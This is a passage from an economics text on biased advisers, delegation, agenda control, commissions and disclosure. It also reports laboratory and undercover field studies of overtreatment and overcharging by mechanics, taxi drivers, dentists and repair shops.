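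Suppose, with invented figures, that the best project for a minister is worth 100 to her, while her official's favourite is worth 60 to her on average. She manages to study the projects properly in 20 per cent of cases, and he does so in 70 per cent. She chooses in 20 per cent of cases, he effectively chooses in 56 per cent (70 per cent of the remaining 80), and neither chooses a project in the other 24 per cent. Her expected gain is 53.6. When a project is chosen, the official effectively makes the decision nearly three quarters of the time, though he has no formal authority.

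If the minister studied the projects more often, she could choose the best one more often. But the official would expect her to overrule him more often, and would put less work into finding good projects. If she gives him the formal right to decide, he works harder because she can no longer overrule him, and she studies less. If his success rate rises to 90 per cent and hers falls to 10, she gains 55, slightly more than before. If his rises only to 80, she gains 50 and should have kept the decision.

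Aghion and Tirole conclude that a principal should delegate decisions that matter more to the agent than to her, and those on which she can trust him, but keep the ones she already understands well. Even without formal delegation, the agent gains real authority when the principal has too much to do or too little time. They give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only when they receive it.

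A superior's formal authority can also make a subordinate less forthcoming. In the model, the official may know something that would make it easier for the minister to study the projects. He gains by telling her if she cannot overrule him, but keeps it to himself if she can and their aims differ enough.

### Saying what the client wants to hear

An adviser may distort advice because he wants the client's approval. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), Prendergast studied managers who cannot objectively measure the quality of a worker's report, and so judge it by how well it matches their own impressions. Suppose a worker estimates from his research that a project will cost 40, but has heard a rumour that his manager expects 60. His best guess of her figure may be 50, so he reports 50. She cannot work back to 40 unless she knows what he had heard. Paying him for agreement encourages him both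 to do the research and to conform, while a flat salary removes both incentives.

In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) found that an adviser may favour the option that looks better even when he and the client agree on which is best. In their example, project one is worth either 1 or 7 to both of them, and project two is worth either 4 or 6, with each project's two values equally likely. Only the adviser knows the actual values. The client can also do nothing, which is worth 0 to the adviser and, say, 5.2 to the client.

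If the adviser always recommended the better project, the client would know that project one was worth 7 whenever it was recommended. If project two was recommended, it would be worth either 4 or 6, with an average of 5, and the client would rather do nothing. Project two has the higher average value before any advice, at 5 against 4, but project one looks better once the adviser has recommended it.

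The adviser responds by recommending project one in a third of the cases where the projects are worth 1 and 4, even though project two is better. Because he now recommends project two less often when it is worth only 4, it is worth 5.2 on average when he does recommend it, just enough for the client to consider it. She accepts project one every time and project two a quarter of the time. An adviser who knows that the projects are worth 1 and 4 is then indifferent between recommending project one, for a certain 1, and project two, for a one in four chance of 4.

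The client understands all this and still gets only 5.75 on average, compared with 6 if she let the adviser choose. Her better fallback harms her, because if doing nothing were worth only 5, the adviser would be honest and she would get 6. If it were worth more than 5.5, no recommendation would persuade her.

Che and colleagues also show how she could do better. If she committed in advance to accepting project two a quarter of the time, the adviser could be honest because he would no longer need to make it look attractive. She would then get about 6.08 on these figures, but she would sometimes have to accept project two when she would rather do nothing.

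### Choosing which options the client sees

Agenda control is the power to decide which options a decision-maker can choose between. It can influence her choice even when she knows exactly what each option would do. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied an agency that wants the largest possible budget and puts a single proposal to voters. If the voters reject it, spending goes to a fixed fallback level.

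Suppose a minister is in the position of these voters. She wants to spend 50, and spending will be 20 if she rejects her official's proposal. She prefers amounts closer to 50, so she will accept anything up to 80, which is as far from 50 as 20 is. An official who wants to spend as much as possible proposes 80. If spending after a rejection would instead be 45, she will accept only up to 55.

A worse fallback thus gives the official more power. The minister never ends up worse off than with the fallback, but she gains nothing from the proposal. If she could amend it, she would choose 50. A longer list of options does not help her if the official writes it. For example, a paper with options of 20, 80 and 120 appears to offer a choice but leads to the same result.

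An official who doesn't know what the minister wants may do better for himself by offering her a range of options instead of a single proposal. Suppose the outcome is 0 if she rejects what he offers, he wants an outcome as close to 100 as possible, and her ideal is equally likely to be 30 or 80. A proposal of 60 is sure to pass, while a proposal of 100 passes half the time. If he lets her choose anything from 60 to 100, she picks 60 if her ideal is 30 and 80 if her ideal is 80. The average outcome is then 70, which is better for him than either single proposal. She is also better off than with a proposal of 60 if her ideal is 80. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) gives conditions under which the official's best range leaves both sides at least as well off as if the minister had told him informally what she wanted and he had then made one proposal.

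### Commissions and disclosure

In Ottaviani's model, commissions bias advice. The adviser wants to give good advice because it brings repeat business, but a fund provider also pays him a percentage of what the client invests. If all clients understand this, they allow for the bias, so the commission makes the advice vaguer without raising investment on average, and the provider gains nothing by paying it.

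However, some clients follow advice literally. Suppose half of them do, the adviser cannot tell which, and his bias is again 0.1. He then recommends 0.2 more than the right amount. The sophisticated clients subtract 0.2 and invest the right amount, which is 0.1 less than he would like. The naive ones invest 0.2 too much, which is 0.1 more than he would like. Because these two errors balance, he has no reason to exaggerate more or less. The sophisticated clients lose nothing, and the naive ones lose 0.04 each.

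Naive clients make exact advice possible, and sophisticated clients benefit at their expense. The fewer naive clients there are, the more each of them loses. If only a tenth are naive, the adviser exaggerates by 1 and the average loss across all clients is 0.10, more than if nobody had received advice.

These figures imply that disclosure can make clients worse off. If all clients were naive, each would lose only 0.01, because taking advice at face value amounts to delegating the decision to the adviser. If a regulator made every client aware of the bias and the commission stayed the same, the loss would rise to 0.031. If only half of the clients understood the warning, the average loss would be 0.02, borne entirely by those who did not. However, a provider has little reason to keep paying a commission that every client takes into account. Naive clients would also do better to ignore the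 advice if the bias exceeded 0.29.

Inderst and Ottaviani later studied how providers compete for an adviser's recommendation. Suppose only one of two funds suits the client, and recommending the wrong one costs the adviser €100 in complaints and lost business. If both funds pay the same commission, he recommends the one more likely to be suitable. If fund A pays €20 more, he recommends it whenever it has more than a 40 per cent chance of being suitable. Equal commissions therefore remove the adviser's financial incentive to favour one fund, just as equal markups remove a mechanic's incentive to favour one repair.

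In *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012), Inderst and Ottaviani found that compulsory disclosure of commissions can backfire. A provider with lower costs can afford a higher commission, which steers more clients to the product that costs less to provide, and disclosure weakens this effect. In *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2012), they found that commissions can reward an adviser for learning which product suits a wary client, but help providers exploit a naive one. Disclosure can protect naive clients, while a ban on commissions may leave the adviser with too little reason to study what the client needs.

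### Several advisers with different interests

An adviser with a stake in the client's decision may reveal the truth if he can hide facts but cannot invent them. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied this case. Suppose a seller has a safety certificate with a grade from 1 to 5 and can show or withhold it. A sceptical buyer assumes that a seller who withholds the certificate has a grade of 1. Any seller with a higher grade then shows it, so the buyer learns the truth. A less sceptical buyer can rely on competition between advisers. If every fact that one adviser wants to hide is one that another wants to reveal, she will see all the evidence even if she never asks what is missing.

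Having more advisers can also leave the client worse off. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that this can happen when advisers have to pay to disclose evidence, because each discloses less if he expects the others to disclose more.

Battaglini (2002) showed that two advisers can reveal the whole truth through cheap talk if the decision has more than one dimension. Suppose a minister has to set spending on roads and rail. One official wants to spend 10 more than she does on each. Another wants to spend 10 more on roads and 10 less on rail. The first agrees with her about the difference between the two budgets, and the second agrees with her about their total, so she asks each official only about the figure they agree on. If the first says that roads should get 20 more than rail, and the second says that the total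 should be 100, she knows to spend 60 on roads and 40 on rail. But if the second official also wanted more of both, neither could credibly tell her the total.

In *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) tested a small version of this game in the laboratory. Clients learned more from two advisers than from one, but how much more depended on whether each adviser shared the client's interest on one of the dimensions.

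In Battaglini's model, both advisers know the whole truth. In Feddersen and Gradwohl's *Decentralized Advice*, each adviser has a different piece of the information, and the meaning of each piece depends on the others. They found that such advisers cannot credibly tell a single client anything, but may be able to tell several clients everything. A minister who divides a question among specialists may therefore learn less than one who asks a single official to study all of it.

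### What the client has to know

Most of these models assume that the client knows the options and how the adviser is biased. Her knowledge of the bias matters here much as her knowledge of the expert's costs does in the theory of sellers. The assumption that she knows both the options and the bias is probably the one that fails most often, because people consult advisers partly because they do not know their options, and advisers rarely say what they want.

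Suppose the minister choosing flood defences thinks her official has a bias of 0.1, but it is really 0.4. If she listens to him, he says "above 0.3" every time, so she always spends 0.65 and loses 0.106 on average. Without advice, she would lose 0.083. Letting him decide would be the best of the three options if his bias were 0.1, but with a bias of 0.4 it is the worst, with a loss of 0.16.

If a client learns more about the problem herself, what she learns may partly replace what her adviser would have told her. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) found that a client's own information can make the adviser's reports less informative.

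Mistakes about the options can harm her just as much. In the earlier example, the minister wants to spend 50. If the true fallback is 45 but her official convinces her it is 20, she will accept 80 when she could have held out for 55. He may also have left out an option at exactly 50, and she cannot ask for it if she does not know it exists.

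## Laboratory markets with human experts and clients

In theory, either liability or verifiability is enough to keep experts honest. Dulleck and colleagues tested this on 936 students, and only liability worked.

Students played 16 rounds of the game described earlier, in groups of four experts and four clients. A solved problem was worth 10 to the client, and the two treatments cost the expert 6 and 2. (Erlei and Meub later used the same numbers with language models.) In the basic version, a computer paired each client with a random expert, and she could not tell whether they had met in earlier rounds. If she refused the expert's prices, both received 1.6. If she accepted, she could tell afterwards from her earnings whether the treatment had worked, but not whether she had needed it.

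With no rules, theory predicts no trade. A client who expects the small treatment will pay at most 3, which leaves the expert a profit of 1, less than the 1.6 the expert earns by staying out. Under either rule, theory predicts that every client will trade and get the right treatment.

### Liability worked and verifiability did not

| | No rule | Liability | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
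| Clients who traded | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Undertreatment | 53% | impossible | 60% | impossible |
| Overtreatment | 6% | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| Overcharging | 88% | 75% | impossible | impossible |
| Share of possible gain achieved | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
| Client's average earnings | 1.00 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 2.37 |

The undertreatment rate covers clients with a big problem, and the other two rates cover clients with a small one.

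Liability nearly doubled trade and brought the market close to the predicted outcome. Experts still overcharged most of the clients they could, but the difference between the two prices was usually small and clients never found out. However, the software enforced liability perfectly, which no warranty or court can do.

Without liability, clients would have earned more by staying out of the market, but they learned this slowly. After a successful treatment, 57 per cent traded again in the next round, compared with 32 per cent after a failed one. Even with no rule in force, 27 per cent of experts gave the right treatment in every round in which they had a client. This is limited evidence of honesty, though, because the average expert met only three or four clients with a big problem.

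Verifiability made no significant difference to trade, undertreatment or the total gain. Dulleck and colleagues concluded that asking the mechanic for the replaced part, as two of them had advised in 2006, could not be an effective remedy.

### Why verifiability failed

The immediate reason was that experts rarely posted equal markups. Under verifiability they should have done so, but they did only about 4 per cent of the time. Their most common offer was 6 for the small treatment and 8 for the big one. If the expert is honest, these prices split the gain equally between expert and client, with 4 each from a small problem and 2 each from a big one. But the markup is 4 on the small treatment and only 2 on the big one, so a selfish expert will always supply the small one.

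At prices that favour undertreatment, a client who anticipates it should accept only if the small treatment costs 3 or less, yet in the offers that clients accepted it cost 5.84 on average. Even where experts could overcharge freely and usually did, a lower price for the small treatment attracted clients, although they were unlikely to be charged that price. The theory assumes that clients can work out an expert's incentives from the prices, but many of these clients could not or did not.

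Equal markups would not have solved the problem either. In the few cases where experts posted them, 40 per cent of clients with a small problem got the big treatment. *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck, 2016) attributes this to social preferences, meaning that experts care about the client's earnings as well as their own profit.

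Suppose the prices are 4 and 8, so that the expert earns 2 from either treatment. A client with a small problem keeps 6 if she gets the small treatment and 2 if she gets the big one. An expert who wants the total gain to be large will give her the small treatment. An expert who dislikes earning less than the client will give her the big treatment, which lowers the total gain by 4 but leaves each of them with 2.

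Kerschbamer and colleagues ran the verifiability game again with 128 new students to see how common each type was. This time the computer set the prices. The big treatment always cost the client 8, a markup of 2, while the price of the small one varied. The table gives the rates for the last ten rounds. Where a cell has two figures, they come from separate groups.

| Price of small treatment | Markup on small treatment | Undertreatment | Overtreatment |
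|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 5% | 91% |
| 4 | 2 | 10% and 24% | 33% and 53% |
| 5 | 3 | 74% and 78% | 0% and 10% |
| 6 | 4 | 88% and 76% | 8% and 0% |
| 7 | 5 | 82% and 64% | 0% and 0% |

Experts mostly followed the money, as the theory says. The surprise is in the row with equal markups, where the theory predicts no mistreatment.

Of the 64 experts, 53 could be classified into four types. Thirteen behaved as the theory assumes, giving the right treatment when it cost them nothing and otherwise taking the larger profit. Another thirteen gave the right treatment even at some cost to themselves. Ten were willing to pay to avoid inequality, which often meant mistreating the client. The remaining seventeen also took the larger profit when there was one, but did not reliably help the client when profits were equal.

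This mixture explains why the market did better than predicted with no rule and worse than predicted with verifiability. The predicted outcome with no rule is already the worst possible, so kind experts can only improve on it. Verifiability with equal markups is predicted to produce the best possible outcome, which envious or spiteful experts can only make worse. These experts can do little harm under liability, because they cannot undertreat, and overtreating costs them 4 without leaving the client any worse off than overcharging would.

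The account explains what experts do at given prices more convincingly than why they choose those prices. An expert who wants to be fair may offer prices of 6 and 8, but so may one who wants to look fair and then undertreat.

Kerschbamer and colleagues suggest choosing experts partly for their attitude to clients, for example by giving weight to volunteer work when hiring for health care jobs. That might help, although applicants would soon start volunteering to get hired. In Ting Liu's model, a larger share of conscientious experts can also leave more problems unsolved.

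### Reputation and competition

In other versions of the 2011 experiment, clients could recognise experts they had dealt with before, choose among four experts after seeing their prices, or do both.

| | Clients who traded | Undertreatment | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| with reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| with competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
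| with both | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| with reputation | 60% | 38% | 30% |
| with competition | 88% | 53% | 34% |
| with both | 93% | 36% | 46% |
| Liability | 82% | impossible | 84% |
| with reputation | 76% | impossible | 72% |
| with competition | 99% | impossible | 92% |
| with both | 98% | impossible | 96% |

With no rule, reputation made clients more willing to trade but did not reduce undertreatment. Overcharging fell from 88 to 62 per cent, yet clients earned slightly less, 0.75 instead of 1.00. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the chance to build a reputation may have made clients too trusting. Earlier experiments on experience goods had found much larger benefits from reputation, probably because buyers of those goods always notice bad quality. In this experiment, an expert who gave everyone the small treatment still satisfied half of the clients.

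Competition lowered prices by about 2 and brought more clients into the market. With no rule, the extra trade produced no larger gain, because so many of the extra clients got a treatment that failed. The increase in undertreatment from 53 to 73 per cent was not statistically significant in the original tests, although Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in *The Economics of Credence Goods – a Survey of Recent Lab and Field Experiments*, call it significant. Under liability, competition more than doubled clients' earnings, to 4.56. Experts earned only 1.23 on average, less than they would have earned by staying out, so prices that low might not last in a market that experts can leave.

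Verifiability did best when combined with both reputation and competition, but even then the market achieved less than half of the possible gain.

Kerschbamer and Sutter also describe an experiment with 320 participants in which Mimra and co-authors compared fixed prices with price competition. Undertreatment and overcharging were more common when experts competed on price. Letting clients see how an expert had served all clients, rather than only how the expert had served them, did not significantly affect undertreatment.

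### Promises and lies

In a laboratory market described in *Guilt from Promise-Breaking and Trust in Markets for Expert Services* (Beck, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2010), an expert could make an unenforceable promise before the client decided how much to pay to enter the market. The expert then chose the treatment and the bill. Most experts made the promise that the theory of guilt predicted, and suitable promises led them to treat clients better, although an unenforceable promise should have no effect on a selfish expert. The researchers published a heavily revised version of the paper in 2013 as *Shaping beliefs in experimental markets for expert services*.

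One proposed explanation is that experts feel guilty about disappointing a client whose hopes they have raised. If so, a promise should matter most when the expert makes it personally and expects the client to believe it, while a standard assurance printed on every invoice may have much less effect.

Without a promise, most people in the expert's role are willing to lie about the diagnosis. Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel (2026) studied this in *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services* with 220 students at a French business school. A solved problem was worth 100 points to the client. The big treatment cost the expert 40 points and the small one nothing. A third of the problems were big. Unlike in the 2011 experiment, experts named a price only after the diagnosis, and clients could refuse it. A large fine for undertreatment acted as liability.

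Experts who saw a small problem called it a big one 68 per cent of the time on average. About 6 per cent of experts never exaggerated, while three quarters did so at least half of the time. Lying was lucrative because clients accepted nearly 80 per cent of offers whether or not the expert lied, and experts who exaggerated a small problem and supplied the small treatment asked for 64 points on average, compared with 43 for honest experts.

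Most of these experts lied only to raise the price. In a few cases, experts exaggerated the problem and also supplied the big treatment. This earned them less than telling the truth would have, because the unnecessary treatment cost them 40. Vranceanu and colleagues suggest that some people feel better about lying if they at least deliver what they charge for.

The researchers had expected more lying when diagnoses were unreliable, because clients would then more readily believe that they had a big problem. In some sessions, the computer reported 5 or 20 per cent of small problems as big. The rate of lying hardly changed, at 67 and 69 per cent. Prices fell when the error rate was 20 per cent, even when the expert honestly reported a small problem, which was always a correct diagnosis. Clients may have trusted the experts less.

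### Second opinions

Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016), in *Second opinions in markets for expert services*, let clients pay for a second opinion, and overtreatment fell significantly. Making the second visit cheaper led more clients to seek one, but did not reduce overtreatment further. This result fits poorly with Wolinsky's argument that search disciplines experts best where visits are cheap. It suggests that experts change their behaviour because a second opinion is possible, and that additional visits add little. An earlier version also reported that the market became more efficient.

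The benefit of a second opinion depends on what the second expert does with the case. In a field experiment on computer repairs by Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2020), *On the value of second opinions*, customers revealed that they already had another expert's opinion, but this made repairs no more likely to succeed and no cheaper. Baumann and Rasch (2024), in *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets*, show in a model that experts who become better at recognising small problems may also lie about them more often, which can cancel the benefit of better diagnosis.

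### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Advisers who only recommend cannot undertreat or overcharge, so the usual remedy is to make them disclose what they stand to gain. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure with jars of coins.

Clients saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more if they estimated its value accurately. Advisers could study the jar up close and sent the client a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more when the client's estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and the researchers told only some of these advisers' clients about this incentive. The table gives rounded averages.

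| What the adviser was paid for | Adviser's suggestion | Client's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16 | $14 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Clients who knew about the conflict went about $6 below the adviser's suggested figure, compared with about $3 for clients who did not know. But disclosure also led advisers to raise their suggestions by $4, more than the extra $3 or so that clients took off. Clients therefore earned less with disclosure, and advisers earned more.

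Cain and co-authors give two reasons for the extra exaggeration. An adviser who expects the client to discount a figure may inflate it to compensate, much as the official does in the cheap-talk model when he expects the minister to subtract his bias. Advisers may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. The client doesn't know how much to subtract, and a high figure influences her even when she distrusts it.

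Disclosure can also put pressure on the client. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain had advisers recommend the worse of two lotteries, from which the advisers would gain. Clients who learned of the conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. Refusing would have suggested that they thought the adviser was dishonest, or would have denied the adviser a benefit they now knew about. The pressure eased when a third party disclosed the conflict, when clients could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later.

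Disclosure works better if advisers can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that conflicted with the client's interest. Advisers were more likely to refuse the incentive if it would be disclosed, and so gave less biased advice. In 2019, Sah found that disclosure could also reduce bias by reminding advisers of a professional duty to put clients first. In both cases, disclosure helped by changing the adviser's behaviour, without relying on the client to correct the advice.

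### Mechanics, stakes and skill

Nearly all these experts were students. For *Car mechanics in the lab* (2014), Beck, Kerschbamer and colleagues recruited 96 apprentice mechanics in their third or fourth year of training and compared them with 140 students from the 2011 experiment. The rules had similar effects on both groups. With mechanics as the experts, the market achieved 11 per cent of the possible gain under neither rule, 62 per cent under liability and 13 per cent under verifiability.

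But the mechanics overtreated far more often than the students. When there was no rule, the mechanics gave the big treatment to 20 per cent of clients with a small problem, compared with 6 per cent for the students. The rates were 11 and 2 per cent under liability, and 25 and 5 per cent under verifiability. Without verifiability, overtreating only lost the mechanics money, because they could have supplied the small treatment and charged the same price.

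Beck and colleagues think the apprentices brought a habit of overtreating from work, where customers notice when a repair fails but seldom when it was unnecessary. The apprentices also differed from the students in education and background, and some may have found the game confusing. Their overtreatment declined over the rounds, which fits either explanation. Beck and colleagues report that it stayed well above the students' rate, but Kerschbamer and Sutter write that the difference eventually became insignificant.

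Even the mechanics did not use their skill in the experiment, because the computer told them what was wrong. A real mechanic has to find the fault, may get it wrong, and can pass off a dishonest repair as an honest mistake. The stakes were also small. In the 2011 experiment, undertreating a client saved the expert €1 and cost the client €2.50. A surgeon can gain far more from an unnecessary operation, but also has a licence to lose and years of training in a doctor's duties to patients. Some of these influences encourage fraud and others discourage it, so the laboratory rates of fraud are a poor guide to the rates in any real profession. The differences in fraud between one set of rules and another are probably more reliable.

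The low rate of overtreatment among students is especially likely to mislead. The students who played experts set their own prices and rarely made the big treatment the more profitable one, while someone else often sets doctors' fees. Their clients also paid their own bills. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe an experiment by Huck and co-authors in which 224 participants played doctors and patients. When insurance spread the cost of unnecessary treatment across all the patients, they went to the doctor more often, and doctors overtreated them more.

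## Undercover visits to garages, taxis, dentists and financial advisers

In an audit study, as economists call it, researchers send undercover clients to working professionals. They prepare a problem whose right answer they know, train a visitor to present it in the same words each time, and record what the expert recommends, does and charges. The expert takes the visitor for an ordinary client and so has no reason to behave unusually well.

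Regulators also make undercover visits. The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General describes an operation in which investigators took state-owned cars to garages. An independent firm inspected each car beforehand to establish what repairs it needed, and again afterwards to check whether the garage had done the work it billed for. One garage allegedly recommended $1,078.10 of unnecessary steering work and $181.12 of unnecessary spark plugs, in addition to repairs the cars did need.

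Undercover visits have an ethical limit in medicine. Researchers can send a healthy patient to a dentist and count the needless fillings, but if they sent a patient who needed a filling, some dentists might not treat him. In some studies of doctors, healthy visitors therefore describe symptoms of a disease they don't have.

### Missed faults and needless repairs at garages

The economist Henry Schneider took a used Subaru to 40 garages after loosening the battery cable and draining some of the coolant. He told each garage that the car had failed to start a few times and asked for a thorough inspection. According to the blog post *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012), 27 garages told him about the loose cable, but only 11 mentioned the low coolant, which can ruin an engine. Ten recommended expensive repairs that the car clearly did not need, such as a new battery or starter motor.

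About a third of the garages Schneider visited missed the cause of the problem he had described, nearly three quarters missed the coolant problem, and a quarter recommended needless work. Summaries of his 2012 article tend to report either the missed defects or the needless work, but not both. Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty and Insurance Coverage in Credence Goods Markets*, write that about 80 per cent of mechanics failed to find all three of the defects he had planted, which is a measure of undertreatment. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer write that more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. That figure is a share of repairs, so it does not mean that half of the garages recommended needless work.

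Overcharging was rare. It happened in 3 of 51 visits and averaged $32, as Rasch and Waibel (2015) report in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?*

The missed coolant looks more like carelessness than fraud, because a garage that overlooks a fault loses the chance to charge for fixing it. The needless starter motors are harder to interpret, because a mechanic may have lied about the need for one or may have overlooked the loose cable and sincerely blamed the starter motor.

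Rasch and Waibel studied German garages with data from the motoring club ADAC, which tests garages using its members' cars. The club's engineers give each car the same five faults, including a loose exhaust, low coolant and a broken number-plate lamp, before it goes in for its regular inspection. The 134 garages in the study found 4.2 of the five faults on average. Six of them, or 4.5 per cent, charged for a repair they had not made.

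These garages found far more of the planted faults than those in Schneider's study. One likely reason is that all five faults were on the car makers' inspection checklists, so a mechanic who worked down the list would come across each one. The cars and countries also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The 4.5 per cent figure is a minimum in one respect, because the club counted only repairs that the garage billed but had not done. It would not have counted a garage that made a cheap repair and billed for an expensive one. But some of the six garages may have made an honest mistake on the bill. These six had found only 3 of the 5 faults on average, compared with 4.3 for the other garages. Rasch and Waibel argue that this is because competent garages have lower costs and so lose more if a suspicious customer leaves. Sloppy work could also explain it, since a garage that overlooks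 faults may keep poor records of its repairs.

### Dishonest, mistaken or careless

An expert who gives the wrong treatment may be dishonest, ignorant or careless. Researchers can rule out ignorance by choosing a problem that no competent expert could get wrong. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, did this with laptops. They bought 12 identical refurbished machines and pulled the memory modules slightly out of their slots, so each laptop only beeped and showed a black screen. A technician who opens the case sees the loose modules at once and can push them back in without new parts. When the researchers later asked 30 repair shops about this fault, 28 called it easy or very easy to diagnose.

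In the simplest version of the experiment, 24 shops charged €38 on average. German shops typically charge about €36 for a diagnosis, and this repair takes almost no extra time once the technician has found the fault. Kerschbamer and colleagues therefore treat a price above the average diagnosis fee as a sign of mistreatment, and 42 per cent of the shops charged more. This is a rough test, because an honest shop with an unusually high diagnosis fee would fail it.

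Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, also looked for a case that left little room for error. They sent one man in his twenties to 180 dentists in the canton of Zurich, always with the same X-ray. He had slight decay that had not gone through the enamel, and Swiss guidelines say that a dentist should leave such a tooth alone and check it a year later. Four dentists who advised the researchers had examined him independently and agreed that he needed no treatment and that the diagnosis took almost no effort. Of the 180 dentists he visited, 50 (28 per cent) recommended at least one filling. Their estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs, about $550.

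The 50 dentists each recommended between one and six fillings, and together they wanted to fill at least 13 different teeth. A dentist who had read the X-ray correctly and only wanted to sell a filling could have chosen the tooth with the visible decay. The disagreement suggests that some of them misread the X-ray or had different views on when to drill, and Gottschalk and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out errors.

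Another approach is to observe the same expert in two settings. In India, Das and co-authors (2016) sent trained visitors to public and private providers to describe the symptoms of one of three diseases. Gottschalk and colleagues report that 70 per cent of the providers gave some unnecessary treatment, and that the rate was high in both sectors. Many private providers lacked medical qualifications, but they put in more effort than the public ones and did about as well at diagnosis and treatment. Doctors who worked in both sectors gave better care in their private clinics. These doctors had the same medical knowledge in both places, so the poorer care in the public clinics must have come mainly from lack of effort or from working conditions.

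Most of the other studies keep the problem the same and change what the expert believes about the client. Honest mistakes should be about equally common with every kind of client, so if foreigners or insured customers fare worse than others with the same problem, ignorance is unlikely to be the reason. However, this comparison misses any mistreatment that all clients receive equally, and a difference could also arise because the expert makes less effort with some clients.

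### How informed the client seems

Balafoutas and co-authors (2013) made 348 undercover taxi trips on 16 routes in Athens. Three passengers, each carrying a satellite tracker, left the same taxi rank one after another for the same destination. One only named the destination, in Greek. Another also spoke Greek but added that he did not know the city, and the third said the same thing in English. Kerschbamer and Sutter, who took part in the study, explain that fares are the same throughout Greece, so a Greek visitor might not know the route but would probably know the tariff, while a foreigner might know neither.

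Drivers took longer detours with both strangers than with the local passenger, with no significant difference between the two strangers. They overcharged 23 per cent of the foreigners but 6 per cent of the Greeks. They therefore tended to cheat on whatever the passenger seemed not to know. The detours added about 5 per cent to the distance and less than €1 to the fare, while an overcharge added about €3.

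Drivers who did not know the way would have got lost with local passengers too, so the difference is good evidence that the detours were deliberate. But drivers charged 77 per cent of the foreigners the correct fare for the distance driven. That is more honesty than the standard theory would predict, since drivers kept the whole fare and would probably never see these passengers again.

These results might suggest that clients should show experts what they know, which reduced antibiotic prescriptions in a study in China. Currie, Lin and Zhang (2011) trained students to visit hospital doctors with identical flu-like complaints. The doctors received a share of what patients spent on medicines at the hospital pharmacy. Gottschalk and colleagues report that doctors prescribed antibiotics in 64 per cent of ordinary visits, compared with 39 per cent of visits in which the student showed knowledge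 of antibiotic misuse. Doctors whose decision depended on that one remark either knew that the drug was unnecessary or had been prescribing what they thought patients wanted.

The Zurich dentists reacted differently. On half of the visits, the patient mentioned that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists give free opinions and was still waiting for an answer. The researchers also varied how well off he looked. He wore an expensive watch and a good suit on half of the visits and said he was a translator at a bank. On the others, he wore cheap clothes and said he was a student. The table shows how many dentists recommended a filling.

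| Patient's appearance | Did not mention the website | Mentioned the website |
|---|---|---|
| Student in cheap clothes | 17 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Bank translator in a suit | 9 of 45 | 12 of 45 |

Mentioning the website made no significant difference to the recommendations. The dentists may have charged slightly more for the diagnosis, 96 francs instead of 89, but the evidence is weak. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that the information in the Chinese study worked because it was simple and applied to anyone with flu, whereas a dentist can always defend a judgement about a particular tooth.

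The researchers had not expected the student to fare worse than the bank employee, since a richer patient can afford more fillings. Dentists may sympathise more with patients who resemble them, or may hope to keep a well-off patient for years. In Athens, taxi drivers were more likely to overcharge passengers who seemed rich. The Zurich result depends on a difference of eight visits and disappeared when the patient mentioned the website, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

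Customers can end up paying more if they tell an expert what they think is wrong. In the laptop experiment, some customers gave the shop a guess based on a website that lists the possible causes of each pattern of beeps. The website listed the memory, which was the actual fault, as the most likely cause and the main board as the second most likely. Other customers gave no guess but set a price limit close to the cost of one of these two repairs. Each version was tested at 23 or 24 shops.

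| What the customer told the shop | Average price |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause or the price | €38 |
| "Probably the memory" (correct) | €45 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than €50 | €47 |
| "Probably the main board" (wrong) | €85 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than €200 | €87 |

A correct guess saved the customer no money, and a wrong one roughly doubled the price. One shop's €450 bill accounts for part of that increase, but the average was still €67 without it. Of the 30 shops in the later survey, 26 said that a wrong guess would not, or probably would not, make the job take longer, so the extra charge is hard to justify as extra work. Shops that heard the wrong guess or the high limit also claimed unrelated and unnecessary work more often, in 10 of 46 cases compared with 5 of 71 for the others.

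About a third of the shops that heard the €50 limit still charged more than that. Those that heard the €200 limit mostly charged far less, which suggests that they did not simply take the limit as the price the customer was willing to pay. Hyndman and Ozerturk's theory may explain the effect of the wrong guess. In that theory, a client who already expects a big problem more readily believes an expensive diagnosis.

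### Who pays the bill

Experts charge more when somebody else is paying. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) tested this in Austrian computer repair shops by having some customers say that an insurance company would cover the repair. Their bills were about 80 per cent higher than those of other customers, who paid about €70 on average. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, the shops mostly billed for more hours than they had worked, though some also replaced parts that were still good.

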